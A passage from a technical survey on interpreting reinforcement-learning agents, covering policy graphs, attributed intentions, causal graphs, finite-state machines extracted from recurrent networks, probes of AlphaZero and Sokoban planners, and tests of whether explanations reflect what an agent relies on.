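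Low entropy is also an unreliable sign that a choice matters. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of an agent that must not go up when a traffic light is red. On red, it picks at random among the three safe directions, so its entropy is high even though going up would be a serious error.

CAPS needs more access to the agent than a plain policy graph does. It uses the agent's estimates of future reward and its action probabilities or values, which an outside auditor may not have. The network that estimates the chance of failure also needs about 100,000 training samples, far more than the graph itself needs. Liu and colleagues checked the graphs by measuring how often the agent took the action that the graph predicted. Across five simple tasks, CAPS roughly matched or beat two earlier methods, except in one grid world where Topin and Veloso's graphs were more accurate.

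### From actions to intentions

People usually explain behaviour by its purpose. A cook who fills a pot with water will say it is for pasta, and won't mention that the pot was empty. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues extend policy graphs to explain an agent's behaviour by its purpose too.

The observer first proposes a *desire*, d, which consists of a set of situations and an action that would fulfil the desire in them. For "deliver soup", the cook must be holding soup and facing the serving area, and the action is "interact". The strength of the agent's intention in situation s is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire:

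I_d(s) = Σ P(p) · P(a_d | last situation in p).

The sum covers every path p through the graph from s to a situation where the agent can fulfil the desire. P(p) is the product of the probabilities along that path, and the last term is the chance that the agent then takes the fulfilling action, a_d. In one Overcooked situation the intention to deliver soup was 0.82. The program can also explain a single action by checking whether it tends to lead to situations where the intention is stronger.

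The observer then chooses a commitment threshold, C, and attributes an intention only where I_d(s) is at least C. A high threshold makes the attributed intentions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. With C at 0.5, one agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time, and its chance of fulfilling that intention, calculated from the graph, was 91%. In another kitchen, the agents that specialized in delivering soup had an attributed intention only 15% of the time and mostly seemed idle.

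The gaps can be useful. In one recording, a cook had no attributed intention for about 80 steps. Both pots were full, and it was waiting for a plate that its partner had not passed. In another kitchen, a pair of cooks scored a respectable total of about 102, but one cook did all the work. The graph showed that the other never got into a position to fulfil any of the proposed desires.

The formula for "intention" measures how likely an outcome is, which is less than the word implies. By this measure, even an agent that picked every action at random had intentions in a few situations, accounting for less than 0.1% of its time, because it was very likely to fulfil a desire in them. The reliability figure can also be wrong if the graph merges situations that the agent treats differently, because the figure is calculated from the graph's own probabilities.

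### Graphs of decisions and graphs of causes

Some graphs of behaviour use the agent's decisions as nodes, rather than situations. In *SYMBXRL*, Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025) draw such graphs for agents that manage mobile networks. They call these knowledge graphs, although the links show which decision follows which, not facts about the world.

The program first translates numbers into logical terms. For example, inc(users, Q4) means that the number of users has risen and is in the top quarter of the values seen so far. This makes the graphs much smaller. For an agent that divides radio capacity among three kinds of traffic, the graph has at most 180 nodes, compared with 31,752 for an earlier method that kept the raw numbers.

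The researchers also compared two agents that choose which of seven users can transmit at the same time. For one group of users, the first agent scheduled as many as possible 58% of the time, and after doing so it repeated the decision 90% of the time. The second agent kept switching between larger and smaller numbers. The graph shows this contrast clearly, but it doesn't show the conditions under which the second agent switches because its nodes don't include them. A separate chart relates decisions to network conditions.

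Duttagupta and colleagues report that an optional component of their method, which changes the agent's actions, raised the median total reward by about 12%. When the agent is about to act, the program searches its records for similar situations and substitutes an earlier action if that action earned more. The component can also enforce a rule. When the researchers barred one user from transmitting for about 500 steps, the program found substitute decisions that still raised the reward, whereas deleting that user from the agent's choices lowered it. These results suggest that the logical terms preserve enough detail to match similar situations, but they are not evidence that the graph explains the original agent, which had overlooked the better actions.

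A causal graph is a stronger claim than any of these, because a link from A to B means that changing A would change B. A link in a policy graph means only that one situation often follows another. Madumal and colleagues (2020) explain agents with *action influence models*, causal graphs in which the links are tied to actions. In a strategy game, for example, a link might run from the number of attacking units to the state of the enemy's base. These models can answer "what if" questions that a policy graph can't.

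*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) states that experts have to supply the structure of an action influence model in advance. Experts who understand the game perfectly may still be wrong about what the agent responds to. The paper also finds the model's links uninformative in games with many units. Attacking units can do little except attack, so a viewer could learn as much by watching.

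Their method learns the links from recordings. For each pair of variables, it fits a model f that predicts how one variable will change, given the other variable and everything else on record. It then estimates the effect of variable x as

τ = f(x = 1, rest) − f(x = 0, rest),

where 0 is the average value of a numerical variable and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The program draws a link if the middle 95% of the estimates are all on the same side of zero.

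In a small strategy game, models built on these links predicted the agent's action 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary decision tree. In Cartpole the decision tree did better, at 94.1% compared with 91.4%. The test included only moments for which the graph contained some cause of the action.

The calculation is valid only if the recorded variables include everything that affects both ends of a link, and people still choose those variables. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) also relies on people's choices, because it learns logical rules for an agent's policy from descriptions that users define. Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs are meant to match the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning.

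### Making a copy that acts from the graph

An explanation can sound sensible but describe the agent's behaviour poorly. To test for this, Climent and colleagues built a second agent that looks up its current situation in the policy graph and takes the action the original agent took most often there. If the graph leaves out something important, the second agent should perform badly.

With the researchers' first copies, the pole often fell or the cart ran off the track, although the ten descriptions had seemed reasonable. The researchers noticed that the trained agents could hold the pole steady at a slight angle, which none of the descriptions covered. They added "stuck left" and "stuck right", and the copies began to work. By the published definitions, though, these descriptions apply only when the pole's velocity is exactly zero, which should be very rare, so it is unclear why they helped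 so much.

The researchers then tested 105 trained agents and their copies, and mixtures in which a random draw at each step decided what controlled the cart.

| What chooses the action | Runs that lasted all 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Trained agent | 78.65% |
| Copy acting from the graph | 78.16% |
| Trained agent or copy, at random | 72.95% |
| Trained agent or a random action, at random | 5.54% |
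| Random actions only | 0.00% |

The copy succeeded almost exactly as often as the original. Performance fell only slightly when the copy made half the decisions in place of the original, but it fell drastically when those decisions were random.

But the copy did not balance the pole in the same way as the original. Across matching runs, the rank correlation between how much the original and the copy moved the cart was only 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the movement of the pole, it was 0.55. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph gives a rough account of the agent's general strategy but may not explain a particular run. For agents with relatively little training, the copies also differed from the originals by succeeding more often.

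In Overcooked, copies that always took the most common action beat the original in two kitchens and failed in another. Copies that chose actions with the same frequencies as the original were more consistent, and Domènech i Vila and colleagues recommend using those for explanations.

The test works well for finding missing descriptions. In one kitchen, each cook can reach only some of the equipment, so the cooks have to pass things over a counter. An agent trained to work with a human-like partner earned about 108 points there. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that its copy earned nothing if the descriptions left out the partner's position. Adding what the partner was holding made no difference, but adding the partner's position brought the copy's score to within a point of the original's.

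A copy can pass the test and still act for different reasons from the original. The Pong agent that Delfosse and colleagues studied followed its opponent's paddle, which was almost always level with the ball. An observer who described the game only in terms of the ball could draw a graph that predicted the agent's moves very well. The copy would also play well, but the graph would give the wrong reason for nearly every move. The mistake would be visible only in games where the opponent was hidden, which ordinary recordings don't include.

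### When the graph leaves out the past

These graphs mostly describe the present, which is a serious weakness when the agent relies on memory. In the corridor, if the graph leaves out the signal's colour, a flawless agent seems to turn left or right at random, and a copy acting from that graph would get only half the original's reward.

The problem might not show up in the usual summary figures. The agent makes 12 decisions per episode, and only the one at the fork looks uncertain, so the graph's average entropy is about 0.08 bits (1/12). That is far below the 0.84 to 1.86 bits that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report for trained agents in Overcooked. The graph looks excellent by that measure, even though it is wrong about the only choice that earns a reward.

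Splitting the fork into one node for each colour corrects the turns but not the rest of the graph. Both signals still lead to a single corridor node, from which the two forks are equally likely. The agent's calculated intention to turn left just after seeing red is 0.5, because half the paths from the red signal go to the fork for green, which never happens in a real episode. The observer also has to add "saw red" to the corridor nodes, which raises the intention to 1.

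Someone first has to think of a description that separates the merged situations. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest looking for stretches where the agent seems to abandon an intention. They mention merged situations as one possible cause; others are an irrational agent or a desire that nobody has proposed. An agent that turns at random would produce the same graph as one that remembers the signal, so the two can't be told apart from the graph alone.

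Automatic grouping does not solve this either. CAPS uses the agent's action when it forms groups, so it might well separate left turns from right turns. Both groups would have the label "at the fork", and the only visible difference between them would be the action that the graph is supposed to explain. An observer could instead add a yes-or-no description for every past event that might matter, but each one can double the number of nodes, and ten could multiply it by 1,024.

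Even a description that repairs the graph may not be the one the agent uses. If the red signal was striped and the green one was plain in every recorded episode, "saw stripes" would fit the agent's turns just as well as "saw red". To tell them apart, someone would have to show the agent a plain red signal and see which way it turned.

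## Reading concepts and memory out of a trained network

Researchers with access to the trained network can check whether the numbers it stores while the agent moves along the corridor encode the signal's colour. They can also change those numbers and see whether the agent turns the other way.

The case for this approach is that the strongest agents are ordinary networks that nobody designed to be readable. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, became superhuman by playing against itself, without a knowledge graph or a concept bottleneck. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers often need to understand a model that is already trained, and that the best-performing models may not have the most readable designs. They concede that an explanation made after training may match a network's reasoning less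 closely than a readable design would.

### Turning a recurrent network into a finite-state machine

To extract a finite-state machine from a trained recurrent network, Koul and colleagues force its memory through a much coarser code:

1. They run the trained agent and save two lists of numbers at every step: the features that the network extracts from the observation, and its memory.
2. They train two *autoencoders*, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. One handles the features and the other the memory. Each number in the compressed code can only be −1, 0 or 1.
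3. They insert the autoencoders into the agent, so that everything it sees and remembers has to pass through the codes. If the agent's score falls, they train it further to reproduce its original action probabilities.
4. They run the agent again, treat each distinct memory code as a state, and record which state follows from each combination of state and observation.
5. They minimise the resulting machine by merging states that are equivalent, meaning that the same later observations would always produce the same actions from either one.

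A code of 64 such numbers has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, but an agent playing Pong used fewer than 400. The original network chooses the actions with its memory rounded to these codes, so any damage from the rounding shows up in its score. By contrast, the copies that Climent and colleagues built from policy graphs were separate agents, which could succeed in a different way from the original.

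Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks where they knew the right answer. In these tasks, the environment is in one of four hidden modes, and the agent has to choose the matching action at every step. In "Amnesia", the current observation is enough to identify the mode. In "Blind", the observations are useless, but the modes follow a fixed timetable, so the agent has to count steps. In "Tracker", the agent has to both count steps and use the observations.

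The extracted machines show these differences. Amnesia's machine has four states and four kinds of observation, and each observation leads to the same state wherever the agent was before, so memory has no effect. Blind's machine has ten states but only one kind of observation, so its path through the states depends on memory alone. Tracker's machine has ten states and four kinds of observation, and the next state depends on both the current state and the observation. In 11 of 12 trials, the method recovered exactly the smallest correct machine. The exception was a Tracker agent with very short codes, which made mistakes and produced a machine of 50 states.

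They then applied the method to six Atari games. The table gives a high-scoring machine for each game.

| Game | Original score | Score with codes | States before minimising | States after | Kinds of observation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
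| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The Pong machine resembles Amnesia's, with one state per action and no use of memory. The Freeway agent moves up at every step. The Bowling agent performs a fixed series of actions and then repeats a loop, whatever is on the screen. This is hard to notice by watching it play.

In Breakout, the player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first board. The agent using the autoencoders' codes never pressed it, because the autoencoders had reconstructed that rare moment badly. An extracted machine can therefore fail at a moment that decides the score, even if it is accurate for most of the game.

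### What minimising hides

A three-state machine is small enough to draw, but a person may still not understand it. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that minimising a machine merges states that mean different things. Images from quite different moments in Pong all led to the same state because the algorithm preserves the agent's actions but ignores what is happening in the game.

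In the corridor, this merging would help if, for example, the agent remembered both the signal's colour and an irrelevant texture. Minimising would remove the texture, which never affects an action, and keep the colour, which determines the turn. The minimal machine would then show only what the agent needs to remember, so the full machine would be a better guide to everything it stores.

Danesh and colleagues start from the full machine and simplify only how it is drawn. For example, they replace a long unbranched series of states with a single arrow. This leaves the *decision points*, the states where the next step depends on what the agent sees. In Bowling, a machine with 630 states had only five decision points.

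They then examine each decision point with an attention map, which compares two images that lead to different branches and calculates how much each pixel contributes to the difference. In one Pong machine, a single decision point led to three possible loops of actions, and the map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The two images were almost identical. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent used that difference to choose its loop, although the highlighted areas make its play look sensible.

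To test whether such choices mattered, the researchers removed branches one at a time, forcing the machine to take the most common branch instead. They left a branch out if the score did not drop. In all seven Atari games they studied, this pruning eventually removed every decision point with no loss of score, so each agent could have played just as well from a fixed list of actions.

This seems to contradict the earlier result for Pong, where Koul and colleagues found an agent that used images and no memory. The machine Danesh and colleagues ended up with used memory and no images, yet both machines scored 21. Both approaches probably work because these versions of the games have no randomness, so the same actions always produce the same images. The image and the number of steps taken then carry the same information, and either is enough to choose the next action. Only a disturbance, such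 as moving the ball in the middle of a game, would show which one an agent depends on.

The pruned machine is also a new policy. Its score shows that the original agent could have won without observing the ball. The original agent did use the image, though, and a different one would have sent it into a different loop. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by whether the temperature is odd or even.

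Observations mattered more in tasks with random starting positions. In CartPole, pruning left two decision points, and the agent switched from pushing left to pushing right mainly according to the pole's velocity. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, 184 of 195 decision points remained, and the researchers could not describe the machine concisely. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes passed through mostly different states. The method is clearest when the agent hardly needs to react to anything, but remembering a fact is most useful when events vary.

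### Probes and AlphaZero's chess concepts

A *probe* tests for a concept that researchers choose in advance, unlike an extracted machine, whose states have no names. Researchers label many situations with the concept's correct value and train a small model to predict that value from the network's internal activity. If the predictions are accurate in new situations, the activity contains information about the concept.

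McGrath and colleagues did this for AlphaZero's chess network, which estimates who will win and which moves are promising. They studied the network without the separate search program that uses these estimates to look ahead. Their concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and from 116 definitions of their own, such as whether a piece is pinned. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions, drawn from 100,000 human games, and tested the probes for numerical concepts on another 30,000 positions.

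Each of the network's 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers, z. For a numerical concept c, the probe predicts

ĉ = w · z + b,

and training chooses the weights w to minimise, in essence,

average of (c − ĉ)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|.

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, which keeps the probe simple. A powerful probe might learn to calculate the concept itself from information the network had never combined. The researchers scored the predictions with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

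Two controls help to interpret the scores. A probe trained on the raw board shows how much of the concept can be read easily without the network. A probe trained to predict random numbers checks that the method can't find just any pattern.

The researchers repeated this at every layer and at many points in a training run of one million steps. Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score for a position, but after 64,000 steps a probe on the tenth layer predicted it with an r² above 0.75. Probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with greater accuracy in later layers. The network therefore seems to compute information about the opponent's next move before the search begins. Accuracy for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave very similar results.

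Some concepts, including threats and differences in the number of pieces, became harder to read in the later layers. The network may use this information for an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe can't read. Someone who probed only the last layer might wrongly conclude that the network had never represented these concepts.

The researchers tested how well a few Stockfish concepts predicted the network's estimate of who would win. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, became a useful predictor after about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000. Before seeing these measurements, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion who co-wrote the paper, compared games between successive versions of the network. He thought the 16,000-step version lost because it misjudged material, and that the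 main advance between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His assessment agrees fairly well with the measurements, but both concern the network's output and don't show how it uses its internal activity.

AlphaZero's order of learning differed in some ways from the history of human play. Early recorded games nearly always open by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players later broadened their choices, whereas AlphaZero began with every opening move about equally likely and then narrowed its choices.

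A probe's errors can also be informative. Among the positions where the probe's scores differed most from Stockfish's, the probe rated 12 as much better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can omit such captures because its search handles them, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for them in advance.

The researchers state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. A probe may detect something that only accompanies the concept, and even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information to choose a move. A low probe score is also ambiguous. Stockfish's "threats" value combines which threats exist with how serious each one is, so a network that detects every threat but weighs them differently would still get a low probe score.

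Testing a concept by changing the chess position is difficult because the change can affect other concepts too. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers could change the network's activity instead, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this may produce a state that never occurs in play, where the network's behaviour may stop making sense. The study looked only for concepts that people already had, though later work searched AlphaZero for ones that were new to grandmasters.

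### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues combined probes with interventions. Their agent plays Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets. It is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network updates its memory three times, in steps the researchers call "ticks".

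The whole Sokoban board is visible, so the agent doesn't need to remember hidden facts as it does in the corridor. Bush and colleagues investigated whether it uses memory to hold a plan. They say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates their consequences, and uses the result to guide what it does. The agent learned only from rewards and had no built-in model of the game to plan with.

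The researchers probed for two concepts for each square: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. They ran the agent for 3,000 episodes, labelled the squares from what it went on to do, and tested the probes on another 1,000 episodes.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted it would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which gives all five labels equal weight and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1. The table compares probes on the second layer of the agent's memory with probes on the raw board, using averages of the published scores for each label.

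| Concept | Area the probe sees | Agent's memory | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent will step from | one square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Where the agent will step from | 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Where a box will go | one square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Where a box will go | 3 × 3 squares | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The single-square baseline is easy to beat because the contents of one square give little information about where a box will go. The small gain from a larger area when the probe reads the agent's memory is more informative. The memory for one square already contains most of what a probe can find about that square's future, so the agent seems to store its plan square by square.

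When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In one level, the arrows at the first tick traced a short route through a corridor. Pushing the box that way would have blocked the corridor and made the puzzle unsolvable. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked.

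These are selected examples, many from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see. In a broader test, they made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately with more ticks, as expected if it was still improving a plan. In versions saved during training, extra time also began to help the agent solve more puzzles at about the stage when the probes became accurate.

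To find out whether the plan affected the agent's actions, the researchers edited it. A probe learns a list of 32 weights, w_k, for each label k. They added this list to the memory g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w_k.

They built levels with a short and a long route, in which the agent normally takes the short one. On squares along the short route they added the weights for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the weights for the direction leading into it. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with weights from untrained probes.

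| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained weights worked far better than random weights in most cases, which is strong evidence that this part of the memory affects what the agent does. Results varied widely between sets of random weights, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

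The edits can also be read another way. A wall always has the label "never", so adding the weights for "never" might make the network treat a square as a wall. The edit would then change the agent's representation of the board before its plan, and the agent would take the long route because the short one seemed blocked. The two readings are hard to tell apart from the agent's route.

### How the network builds its plan

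Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan of another DRC agent for Sokoban directly from its hidden state, without probes. The hidden state has 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square. They inspected every channel by hand and labelled 59 as "path channels". In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means a box on that square will move right.

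They tested these labels by erasing a channel's previous value at each step and letting the network recompute it from the current observation. The channel could still respond to the visible board but could no longer carry a plan forward. Erasing the 59 path channels this way cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the other group, still cut the rate by 41.3%. This shows that the agent relies on what the path channels carry from step to step, which a probe's accuracy could not have shown.

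Some path channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later ones. If one box has to cross a square going down and another has to cross it later going right, the long-term "right" channel is active well in advance, while the short-term "right" channel becomes active only after the first box has passed. The agent can therefore keep two plans for the same square without mixing them up.

The researchers then read from the network's weights how it constructs a route:

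- **Starting.** The network marks possible first moves next to boxes and possible last moves next to targets.
- **Extending.** Certain weights copy a mark to the next square in the same direction. Weaker ones allow a turn, so the network tends to continue straight where it can.
- **Cutting back.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it.
- **Choosing.** If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

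The weights also explain why the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes. The shorter route connects a box to a target in fewer ticks and then suppresses the longer one, so the agent doesn't appear to compare their lengths. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer route. They also multiplied the extending weights by 1.4, after which an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 board. An explanation that lets people predict the effects of changes like these is more convincing than one that only matches past behaviour.

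Taufeeque and colleagues compared how often direct edits to the channels and edits based on probes made the agent take a different action that the researchers had chosen. For channels about the agent's own movement, direct edits worked 53.2% of the time and probe-based edits 20.7%. For box movement, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%. They conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal representation", because probes also give weight to channels that only happen to vary with the plan. That criticism fits the agent-movement probe much better than the box-movement probe. Edits to channels that hold the next action worked about 99% of the time, but those channels come just before the output, so this result provides little evidence about planning.

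If the network that Bush and colleagues edited also uses negative numbers for obstacles, "there is a wall here" and "don't go this way" may be partly the same signal. There may then be no sharp distinction between changing the network's representation of the board and changing its plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues call their agent a "mesa-optimizer", a learned system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Their evidence that it searches is detailed, and they found the main mechanisms in four other networks they trained. Their suggestion that the path channels resemble an estimate of future reward is weaker, since they report that the channels' values don't include the game's penalty for each step. They also couldn't find a meaning for 21 of the channels. The DRC is also unusually easy to read because its memory is laid out like the board, whereas the LSTM in the corridor has no such layout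 to show where the signal's colour might be stored.

### Explaining single neurons

Another approach describes individual neurons. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, begin with simple yes-or-no concepts and join them with "and", "or" and "not". For each neuron, an algorithm searches for the combination of up to five concepts that best matches the situations in which the neuron is active. The measure of fit is the Jaccard score,

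J = (situations where both are true) / (situations where at least one is true).

One agent played blackjack, in which a player takes cards and tries to get close to 21 without going over. Neuron 28 was active almost exactly when the player's total was between 17 and 21, a description with a fit score of 0.92. Each unit of its activity adds 0.371 to the value of stopping and 0.157 to the value of taking another card, so it favours stopping on a high total. Neuron 17 was active when the dealer showed a card from 7 to 10. The description of neuron 60 was more complicated, involving totals of 20 and 21, an ace and the dealer's ten, and it fitted less well, with a score of 0.60.

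To check the descriptions, the researchers changed the situation so that a neuron's concept no longer applied. When they changed the player's total from 20 to 14, neuron 28 became inactive and the agent switched from stopping to taking a card. In Lunar Lander, moving the spacecraft from right to left of centre turned off another neuron, and the agent fired a different engine.

These tests support the descriptions of when the neurons are active, but they are weak evidence that the neurons caused the actions. A new total changes the input to the whole network, and any competent blackjack player would stop on 20 and take a card on 14. A stronger test would keep the cards the same and switch off only neuron 28.

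The method also depends on hand-designed concepts, which in these experiments all describe the current situation. To recognise a neuron that remembers the red signal, it would need concepts that describe past events.

Single neurons are a good unit of explanation only if the network keeps its information in a few of them. Norton (2026) describes an extreme case in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where the agents' image-processing layers had fixed random weights. In a version of Pong without randomness, the next layer passed on all task-relevant information through one to three of its 64 neurons. Removing the active neurons reduced the agents to random play, as expected when little or nothing else could reach the rest of the network. In agents with trainable image layers, 55 to 64 of the neurons were active, and there is no reason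 to expect each one to have a simple meaning.

### Sparse autoencoders on policies

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives one reason single neurons can be hard to interpret. A policy has to represent far more quantities than a layer has neurons, so each neuron mixes several quantities, and a single quantity, such as whether a robot's gripper should close, is spread over several neurons.

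A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. Like the autoencoders that Koul and colleagues inserted, it converts a layer's activity into a code and then reconstructs the activity, but its code is usually longer than the original list of numbers and almost entirely zero. Training reduces a loss of the form

(reconstruction error) + λ × (total activity in the code).

The second term penalizes using many entries at once. This is meant to make each entry, or *feature*, stand for one quantity that is present in only some situations. Researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance, but they still have to work out what each feature means.

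Researchers have also applied this method, already common in work on language models, to policies for robots and games. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) studies a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. The researchers recorded 500 attempts at tasks and trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. They looked for features associated with success or failure. Even if no feature had any real connection with failure, about 100 of the 2,048 would pass a conventional 5% significance test by chance.

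*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to an agent that must put objects into buckets according to a hidden rule. The researchers compared the features with human concepts, such as which shape and which bucket the agent selected. They also trained the code to predict the agent's action preferences, so that it would keep information relevant to behaviour. A match with "selected bucket" is therefore less impressive, because the bucket is part of the action that the code learned to predict. Features that tracked the hidden rule independently of the current choice would reveal more about how the agent decides.

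Sparse autoencoders could help find memories, but only in the parts of an agent that carry information forward. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, the policy receives the current camera image and a fixed instruction at each step, so a feature might show that the gripper is about to close, but it can't show that the robot remembers an object now hidden from the camera. In the corridor, researchers would have to train the autoencoder on the LSTM's memory as the agent moves from the signal to the fork, look for a feature that is active only after a red signal, and switch it off before the agent turns.

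## Do the explanations show what the agent relies on?

Suppose a researcher finds a number in the corridor agent's LSTM that is high after a red signal and low after a green one. The researcher might conclude that the agent remembers the colour, or that it turns left because it remembers the colour. The second claim needs more evidence than the first.

### Four claims about a remembered fact

People who explain an agent's memory may be making any of four claims:

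- The agent *stores* the colour if its memory state at the fork differs after red and after green.
- A person can *decode* the colour if a probe, or some other reader, can predict it from the memory state.
- The colour *receives attention* if the network gives a large attention weight to the input that carries it.
- The agent *relies* on the colour if changing the stored colour, and nothing else, changes the turn or its probability.

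An agent relies on information only if that information helps determine its behaviour. An agent that always turns left does not rely on the colour, even if a probe can find a clear trace of it in the LSTM. For this reason, *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), which uses probes to predict an agent's upcoming need for memory, describes its claims as predictive, not causal.

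An agent can also rely on something for one behaviour and not for another. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an exploratory test on a small language model that mentions several candidate answers in its written reasoning. Just before the model mentioned one candidate, the researchers replaced its internal state with the state from before it mentioned another. The model then mentioned the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap.

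Removing a memory can also mislead researchers about whether an agent uses the memory's content. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, one agent for web tasks stored only short summaries of lessons from past attempts. It succeeded less often when the researchers removed the summaries, but replacing them with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols made little difference. The agent seems to have benefited from having text there, regardless of its content. Other agents, which also stored step-by-step records of past attempts, depended on the content of those records.

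*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns these concerns into a definition of faithfulness with two conditions. An explanation's importance scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated error, and the interventions must produce situations that the model's training prepared it for. If a researcher sets half of an LSTM's memory to zero and the agent turns the wrong way, the cause may be a memory state that never occurs in normal use, rather than the loss of information about colour.

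### How much of the past an action needs

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-Remember*, measure how much information the past carries about an action. They work with robots that learn by imitating an expert. In one task, the robot watches a video of someone either lifting a cube or pushing it with a peg, and must then move the cube the same way. The scene in front of the robot is identical in both cases, so only its history can tell it what to do. The measure is

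I(a; h | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | o, h),

where a is the action, o the current observation, h the history of earlier observations and actions, and H the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. It is the amount by which knowing the history reduces uncertainty about the action for someone who can already see the current observation.

At the fork in the corridor, left and right are equally likely given the observation, so H(a | o) is 1 bit. The history determines which way the agent turns, so H(a | o, h) is 0 and the measure is 1 bit. In the corridor cells, the agent always walks forward, so the measure is 0.

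A memory m, computed from the history, divides this information in two:

I(a; h | o) = I(a; m | o) + I(a; h | o, m).

The first term is what the memory keeps, and the second is what it discards. The table shows the split at the fork for three memories, assuming that the texture and the other facts are unrelated to the colour.

| What the memory contains | Size of the memory | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
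| The signal's colour | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| The colour and a yes-or-no texture | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Fifty other yes-or-no facts | up to 50 bits | 0 | 1 bit |

A graph with fifty accurate triples can therefore be useless for explaining the turn. Yu and colleagues make a similar criticism of robot memories that keep the video frames whose pixels change most, since a change in lighting would fill the memory with information that doesn't help the robot act. They instead train a memory to keep what predicts the expert's action. A robot with this memory succeeded in 38.6% of attempts on 16 tasks, compared with 32.2% for the best memory that compresses the history into a learned code and 17.9% for a robot without memory.

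Their measure uses the expert's actions, so it describes what an agent needs to remember. To study what a particular agent uses, a researcher would replace the expert's actions with that agent's own. For the agent that always turns left, the measure would then be 0, however well the agent stores the colour.

Even then, the measure only describes which features occur together in the recordings, so stripes that appear on every red signal and no green one carry the same 1 bit as the colour. A part of the memory can also score 0 and still be essential. Suppose stripes and colour are unrelated, and the agent stores one bit for "striped" and another for "striped and red, or plain and green". Neither bit alone gives any information about the colour, but together they determine it, so the agent needs both.

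### When the agent stores the signal twice

Suppose the agent stores the colour both in a readable graph and in its LSTM. Each copy holds the full bit, so once we know one, the other adds no information. Deleting only one copy leaves the agent's choice unchanged and makes that copy seem irrelevant, as with the two facts about Sarah and the kitchen.

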